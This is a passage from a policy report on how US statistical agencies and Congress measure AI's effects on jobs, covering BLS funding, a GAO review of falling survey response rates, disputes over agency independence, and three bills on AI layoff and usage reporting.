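On 21 April 2026, a group of senators instead asked for more funding, in a letter coordinated by Mark Kelly's office and sent to the leaders of the two subcommittees that fund BLS and the Census Bureau (U.S. Senate, 2026). They requested $10 million to enlarge the CPS sample, $20 million to modernize the survey and $8 million to collect more data on AI through BTOS. They argued that federal data could not capture AI's effects in real time or in enough detail, especially for young workers, and cited the Dallas Fed's analysis of the CPS.

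The April letter was better aimed than the March letter. In March the senators asked for more questions, but the main weakness of the CPS is that too few people answer it. The April letter asked for more respondents and specified funding, though the amounts were modest. The $20 million for modernization is a third of what the agencies say their plan would cost each year.

House appropriators approved their bill by 34 votes to 28 on 9 June, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give BLS $8 million more than in 2026, an increase of 1.1%, which is probably too small to keep up with rising costs. Even if BLS spent all of the increase on the CPS, it would cover only about a quarter of the $30 million that the April letter sought for the survey. BLS still did better than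 the Labor Department as a whole, which the same bill would cut by 27%, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Eye Major Funding Cut for Labor Department* (2026).

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 16 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. In the separate bill that funds the Census Bureau, the 2030 census takes priority. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* promises "substantial additional resources" for the census, which the Constitution requires, unlike a survey of businesses' AI use.

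Neither bill had become law by early December. On 1 September, the House cleared a stopgap that funds the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The most likely next step was another stopgap. Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee and signed the March letter, said "Everybody's talking about a continuing resolution" and expected it to last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House wanted extra items in the stopgap, such as missile defense and firefighting.

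A stopgap generally holds agencies at their existing funding. BLS would avoid the administration's cut for a few more months and would have to wait for any increase. It could still pay for a few questions out of its existing budget, but it could hardly plan a larger sample while Congress renews its funding a few months at a time.

### What GAO found

GAO published its review of the monthly jobs report in June. It interviewed 14 organizations and experts that know the data well, including the Federal Reserve Board, Goldman Sachs and two former BLS commissioners. All 14 said the jobs report met users' needs, and 12 considered its accuracy acceptable. Ten were satisfied with the level of detail. This is compatible with the senators' request, because GAO asked about economic policy and business decisions in general, and people can judge whether the economy is slowing without a separate figure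 for bookkeepers.

The review was less reassuring about the future. Between October 2015 and September 2025, the response rate fell from 87% to 69% in the household survey and from 62% to 42% in the monthly employer survey. BLS had required the household survey to be precise enough to detect a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate, but in April 2025 it relaxed the requirement to 0.3 points. Over roughly the same decade, it raised its target for the number of monthly estimates it publishes from the household survey, from 14,900 to 19,900.

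BLS lowered its target for the employer survey from 25,450 monthly estimates to 22,900, partly because of falling response rates. It no longer reports employment in some small industries, such as breakfast cereal manufacturing. If it can't publish a headcount for these industries, it will struggle to add detail on AI.

BLS also has fewer people to ask for advice. In February 2025 the Labor and Commerce departments abolished three advisory committees, saying they had fulfilled their purpose. Members had advised on the pandemic questions in the CPS, the plan to let households answer online and changes to a supplement on unusual work arrangements. They would have been obvious reviewers for questions on AI. BLS officials acknowledged the gap but told GAO they were not developing a plan to fill it, because resources were limited and they were putting data quality first.

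GAO recommended that BLS make such a plan, explain how it checks the employer survey for bias from missing responses, and publish a summary of the results. BLS agreed to the two recommendations on the employer survey. It did not oppose the one on outside advice, but pointed to the channels it already has. None of the three requires BLS to do anything about AI, though outside advisers would make it easier to write good questions.

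### Disputes over independence

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the BLS commissioner, hours after the agency reported weak job growth and large downward revisions for the previous two months. His stated reason was that the numbers were "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the decision, saying that removing "people who are just trying to create noise against the president" would improve the data. He also called the independence of statistical agencies "nonsense". A senator's letter to Lutnick of 23 September 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), collects these remarks.

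Trump offered no evidence that anyone manipulated the figures, and none has emerged since. BLS has continued to publish bad news. On the day the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, the agency revised its figures for May and June down by more than in any report since the one over which Trump fired McEntarfer. Matsumoto's appointment also reassured some critics. Erica Groshen, who led BLS from 2013 to 2017, told Mutikani that Matsumoto was the kind of commissioner the agency had had in the past.

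Groshen also fears that the administration will strip statisticians of job protections by moving them into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. The category is meant for people who influence policy, and the administration plans to move an estimated 50,000 federal employees into it. Groshen argues that statisticians do not influence policy themselves, even though their numbers do.

On 19 August 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, issued a revised policy on scientific integrity. According to the September letter, it drops a commitment to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, and no longer provides for independent reviews of methods. The senator wrote that Lutnick owed the public "a clear explanation". The policy does not cover BLS, but it applies to much of the work the senators want, because the Census Bureau runs BTOS and interviews households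 for the CPS.

Critics connect the change to a report the Census Bureau published the day before, on noncitizens voting in the 2020 election. House Oversight Democrats called the report's methods section sparse, complained that the report did not list all its sources, and demanded that Cook withdraw it. The September letter cites press reports that political appointees at the bureau had cut off contact with career experts in July and that the report surprised even senior officials. Trump said the report proved that he had won in 2020, and Lutnick called it "just the beginning". The critics are mostly Democrats, but the complaint about missing sources does not depend on politics, because outsiders cannot check a match between two sets of records without knowing which records were used.

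A June decision by the Commerce Department could harm jobs data more directly. The department barred "noise infusion", in which statisticians alter figures slightly at random so that nobody can work out the details of one person or business from a published total. The bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which Tucker used to study young workers in AI-exposed industries, have long relied on this method. Unless the bureau finds another way to protect employers' information, it may have to withhold many of the detailed figures, and those for young workers in one industry and state would be among the first withheld.

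In November the bureau also lost Donna Daily, who headed the American Community Survey office and had worked there for more than 35 years. According to Schneider, Trump appointees pushed her out. Schneider's source, a former insider, described friction between her and the bureau's political leadership. Researchers had used the survey to check whether the gap among young workers in ADP's payroll records also appeared nationally.

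There is no sign that anyone has tampered with the bureau's figures on AI. But people and businesses answer most of these surveys voluntarily. A company that doubts the bureau's independence may be less willing to report that AI has reduced its staff, particularly since the president champions AI.

### Repair the old surveys or start counting now?

BLS has put fixing its existing survey ahead of adding questions about AI. It has an eighth fewer staff and response rates are falling, so assigning economists to AI questions would take them away from the switch to online answers. A longer interview may also drive away more respondents, which could make the unemployment rate less reliable, and that rate matters to more people than any figure on AI would.

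The argument against waiting is that some data are impossible to collect later. During the 43-day government shutdown of 2025, for example, nobody collected October's household data, so the country has no unemployment rate for that month. BLS held public forums in May 2026 on how to deal with the gaps, but it could not go back and do the interviews. Similarly, interviewers could ask people in 2029 whether they had used AI in 2026, but few would remember how often.

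Waiting would also shrink the group of workers who do not use AI. If half of workers use it, the CPS could estimate the difference in monthly job-loss rates between users and non-users with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. If nine in ten use it by 2029, the margin would be about 0.5 points, before allowing for the survey's complex design. Non-users would then be a poor comparison group, since many would be in jobs such as roofing that have little in common with office work.

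More than half of workers had used AI on the job by March 2026, so a new survey cannot collect baseline data on them from before they first tried it. But only about 13% used it every day, so a survey that started soon could still follow many people as they moved from occasional to daily use.

Which argument is stronger depends on the survey. For the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), repair should come first, because fewer than half of the sampled employers respond and the senators' questions would make the form much longer. The new youth cohort should start without waiting for repairs, because each year of delay loses a year of data on its members' adolescence.

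A CPS supplement on AI should not wait either. It would not affect the unemployment rate for the month it runs, and if it cost as much as the supplement on internet use, it would take 0.15% of BLS's 2026 funding. The main constraint is staff time, which BLS could reduce by borrowing questions the Census Bureau has already tested in its other surveys.

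## Which bills would turn the request into law?

The senators' March letter relied on a sentence that only "encourages" BLS to study AI. A law could require BLS to do so, and several of the signatories have tried to write one. Of the three bills closest to the letter, only the AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require the agencies to add AI questions to their surveys. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make employers report layoffs and hires due to AI, and the Workforce Transparency Act would invite companies to share data on how people use AI. None had become law by early December 2026.

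*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 to assess or address AI's effects on work. The bills mainly aim to improve data and expand training. The six include the Clarity and PREPARE acts, but the Transparency Act came about six weeks too late to be counted. In June, Young, Kelly and Banks introduced another bill, on the BLS surveys.

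### The Clarity Act: a quarterly count from employers

Hawley introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 5 November 2025, with Warner as cosponsor. Employers would have 30 days after each quarter ends to report to BLS the number of workers laid off, workers hired, posts left unfilled and people in retraining. They would count only changes "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill does not define.

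The number of unfilled posts would be new information, because neither the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) nor layoff notices record them. But the bill covers only posts that somebody held during the previous quarter. A growing company that would once have created 30 trainee posts but now creates none because of AI would not have to report them.

The duty to report would apply to publicly traded companies of any size and to federal agencies. The Labor Department would have 180 days to issue rules on which private companies to include, based on factors such as staff numbers, revenue and industry. BLS would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the end of the quarter, 30 days after the employers' deadline. The bill has no penalty of its own for employers that fail to report or report falsely.

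Democrats Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs and Republican James Moylan followed with a House version on 19 June 2026, according to *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, 2026).

### The PREPARE Act: surveys, forecasts and layoff notices

Banks introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339) on 3 December 2025. Its cosponsors include Hickenlooper and Hassan, who also signed the March letter, and Republicans Jon Husted and Roger Marshall, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

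The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), available in full in AGORA's database of AI legislation, would give the Census Bureau and BLS a year to add or improve AI questions in five surveys. These are the Current Population Survey (CPS), the Annual Business Survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the American Time Use Survey and the Occupational Requirements Survey. Approval of new questions commonly takes six to nine months, so the deadline is realistic. The questions would cover the kinds of AI people use, how often they use it, which tasks and occupations it affects most, and how it changes skills and output.

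The March letter made specific requests about three surveys, but the bill's list includes only one of them, the CPS. The bill leaves out the National Longitudinal Surveys and JOLTS, which was the subject of the senators' most detailed request.

In other respects the bill goes beyond the letter. It would give the Census Bureau 18 months to publish figures on how workers move between occupations, covering at least 15 occupations that AI may affect, or explain why it could not. These figures could show, for example, how many customer support workers become nursing assistants. The bureau could draw on company payrolls and state wage records that include occupations.

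The Labor Department would also have to forecast employment in at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead. Unlike current BLS projections, the forecasts would normally be ranges, from the 20th to the 80th percentile of likely outcomes. If the forecasters judged their uncertainty well, the actual number would fall within the range about 60% of the time. The department would later publicly score the experts' forecasts against simple alternatives, such as extending the past trend.

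The bill would also require the department to open the AI Workforce Research Hub, which it has been planning since 2025, within 90 days. That requirement would lapse after four years.

The bill authorizes a total of $53.5 million through fiscal year 2030, with the largest amount, $18 million, for the forecasts. An authorization only permits Congress to provide the money later. The bill authorizes no extra money for the survey questions, the figures on moves between occupations, or the hub. The department could use some of BLS's research money to run the hub. BLS, already short of staff, would have more work and possibly less money for its existing work.

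The layoff disclosure builds on the federal WARN Act, which requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff, the employer would have to say so in the notice, describe the AI and its use, give a good-faith estimate of its share of the job losses, and list any retraining it had provided. The bill adds no new penalty, but employers that break the existing notice rules can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay, and a court might apply that penalty to a missing AI statement.

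### The Transparency Act: data that companies choose to share

Warner and Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 30 April. Under the bill, AI companies and customers with negotiated contracts could send the Labor Department totals showing what kinds of tasks people use AI for, in which places and age groups, and how that use changes over time. The bill does not include layoffs, hires or pay in this data.

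The data would have to be at least 91 days old. The department would combine the submissions in a public database without naming the companies that sent them, and nobody could obtain the original submissions under the Freedom of Information Act. Federal agencies could not treat a company worse for choosing not to take part.

Although the bill is voluntary, it is the only one of the three with its own enforcement clause, which would let the department seek a court order against a company that knowingly misrepresented its data.

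A short provision near the end of the bill may be the most useful part for the dispute over young workers. Under it, BLS would set up a working group on publishing labor data by age and occupation together. ADP's payroll records are so valuable because they combine the two. The bill sets no deadline for this work.

### One company under three bills

Suppose a publicly traded company has 2,000 employees, 250 of them at a customer support center. It installs an AI system that answers most questions and cuts 120 support jobs by laying off 100 people in February and leaving 20 posts empty after people quit. It also hires five engineers to run the system.

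| | Clarity Act | PREPARE Act | Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must report | 100 layoffs, 20 unfilled posts and 5 hires | AI's estimated share of the 100 layoffs | Nothing |
| Who receives the report | BLS, by 30 April | The workers, the state and the local government, 60 days before the layoffs | The Labor Department, if the company or its AI supplier volunteers data on AI use |
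| What the public would see | A report on the BLS website by 30 May | The notice, if the state publishes it | Combined figures on AI use, with no company named |
| Penalty for not reporting | None in the bill | No new one, but WARN Act penalties might apply | None |

The company would report the Clarity Act numbers only if it considered all these changes substantially due to AI. It could instead decide that weak sales were the main reason and report zero. If AI and weak sales both contributed to every layoff, the company would have to count all 100 or none under the Clarity Act, but in a PREPARE Act layoff notice it could attribute, say, 70% of the losses to AI.

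It is unclear whether BLS would make the company's name public. The Clarity Act requires BLS to publish the underlying data and provides confidentiality only for private companies. But BLS normally promises employers confidentiality, and if it published only industry totals, nobody could trace the 100 layoffs to this company.

Under the PREPARE Act, the result depends on where people work. Under the WARN Act, a layoff of fewer than 500 people is a mass layoff only if it affects at least 50 workers and about a third of the staff at a single site. The 100 workers are 40% of the support center's staff, so the company must give notice. If all 2,000 employees worked at one site, the same 100 would be 5% of the staff, and their layoff would not count as a mass layoff.

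The PREPARE Act's wording also leaves a gap. It requires the AI statement only for mass layoffs, which the WARN Act defines separately from plant closings. If the company replaced the entire support center with AI and closed it, the company would still have to give notice but could leave AI out of it. Adding the words "or plant closing" would fix this.

The Transparency Act would reveal little about this company. If its AI supplier took part, the database might show more customer service work done with AI in that state, but nothing would connect the increase to the 120 jobs.

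### Should reporting be mandatory?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all support the voluntary bill, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026). Chan Park, who runs OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada, said it would help ground policy "in evidence rather than speculation". Microsoft mentioned productivity gains and new jobs in its statement, but not job losses. Supporting the bill commits these companies to little, since they could choose whether to take part and would not have to report anyone's layoffs. The bill also has independent supporters, including Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study of young workers. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, backs it only as a first step.

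*Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection*, a policy alert from the Conference Board, a business membership organization, suggests that the other two bills are likely to concern employers more because of their mandatory disclosure and focus on job losses. It advises companies to start recording where they use AI and how it affects staffing decisions, so that they can support any later claim about layoffs. Keeping those records is probably the main burden, because defending the four numbers could take much longer than the few minutes needed to fill them in.

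Unions have pushed for mandatory disclosure in the states. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the state's new law on AI in layoff notices, as Giella reports. At the federal level, the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers have endorsed Senator Mark Kelly's broader bill, which would tax large technology companies to pay for worker training and support. Erika McEntarfer, the BLS commissioner whom Trump dismissed, also praised the bill, according to *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026).

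The best argument for mandatory reporting is that companies with bad news tend not to volunteer it. Suppose ten of 100 companies have cut jobs because of AI. If 60 of the other 90 volunteer a report but only one of the ten does, the data will show cuts at 1 in 61 companies, or 1.6%, when the true figure is 10%. The PREPARE Act, which has its own program for voluntary data on AI use, would require BLS to look for and reduce this kind of bias. But BLS could not fully correct for differences it cannot observe.

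However, mandatory reporting does not guarantee honest answers, as New York's experience with layoff notices suggests. GovAI also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and the Clarity Act has no penalty to deter a company from reporting zero. Other companies may overstate AI's role in their layoffs. Horsford accuses companies of using AI "as cover to push workers out", and they could repeat that excuse on the official form his bill would give them.

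A company may answer more frankly if its name stays secret, and the PREPARE Act would bar officials from using the voluntary data for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. But laid-off workers cannot challenge a wrong reason for their layoffs when it is counted in an anonymous total, as they could if it appeared in a public notice.

None of the three bills expressly requires employers to report basic facts, such as when they installed an AI system and how many support workers they had before and after. The Clarity Act would let the Labor Department ask for more information, and requesting these facts might be the most valuable use of that power.

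### The July hearing

On 29 July 2026 the Senate subcommittee on employment and workplace safety, which Banks chairs, held a hearing on AI and the workforce. Banks and Hickenlooper used it to promote the PREPARE Act. The witnesses largely played down the risk of mass unemployment, but Hawley has cited forecasts that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. This difference helps explain why Hawley's bill counts lost jobs while much of Banks's deals with changes in tasks and moves between occupations.

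Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, supported the PREPARE Act and asked for standard definitions, so that surveys would measure the same thing. The bill would require the agencies to consult each other on what counts as AI, but to agree only where it was "appropriate and feasible".

Ken Clark, who heads EmployIndy, the workforce board for Indianapolis, also backed the bill. He thought the greatest long-term risk was disruption of the career pathways through which workers gain experience. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes hiring by skills instead of degrees, was more concerned about mid-level jobs. He argued that a company that automates the demanding parts of a job may lose the work that prepares people to become supervisors. In *Written Testimony of Justin Heck* (2026), he complained that the public debate is almost entirely about whether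 AI will augment or automate jobs. A count of layoffs would not show disrupted career pathways or the loss of work that prepares supervisors. The PREPARE Act's figures on moves between occupations could reveal some of these changes, for example if fewer support workers went on to become managers.

Palagashvili, the labor economist from the Mercatus Center, was the most cautious about blaming AI for the fall in young workers' employment. She called the PREPARE Act a step in the right direction but wanted several changes. She suggested linking business surveys to employment records and having the CPS ask workers whether AI had changed their duties, hours or need for training. She also proposed that the research hub publish one annual report with BLS, the Census Bureau, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, since each has only some of the relevant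 information.

Her other concern was work that moves outside companies. Between early 2024 and early 2026, applications to start businesses that showed no plans to hire rose 26.8% in four sectors highly exposed to AI, including professional services and finance. They fell 0.4% in construction and wholesale trade. Applications from businesses likely to hire fell 6.4% in the exposed sectors. A count of layoffs would miss such a shift, whatever its cause. Palagashvili wants the Census Bureau to publish a regular series on new businesses that are unlikely to employ anyone, but none of the three bills provides for one.

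### What happens when this Congress ends

By early December there was no sign of a vote on any of the three bills, in committee or on the floor. A House subcommittee held a hearing on workplace law after the November elections, but it was about the PRO Act, a bill on union organizing, according to Littler's *Policy Week in Review* (2026).

Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it will get a new number, need new cosponsors and return to committee. The most likely way to pass one of the three bills before it lapses would be to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the stopgap funding bill due by 11 December.

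Parts of the PREPARE Act could also return in a larger bill. On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes a similar layoff disclosure, research hub and changes to federal surveys. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), expected no progress before the August recess but was watching for momentum in 2027. The draft's most disputed feature would override state laws on AI development for three years, and labor advocates oppose the draft. If the jobs data provisions moved forward in this bill, their passage would depend on the outcome of that wider dispute.

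Even if Congress passed the PREPARE Act in mid-2027, the agencies would have until mid-2028 to revise their surveys, and employers would not have to mention AI in layoff notices before then.
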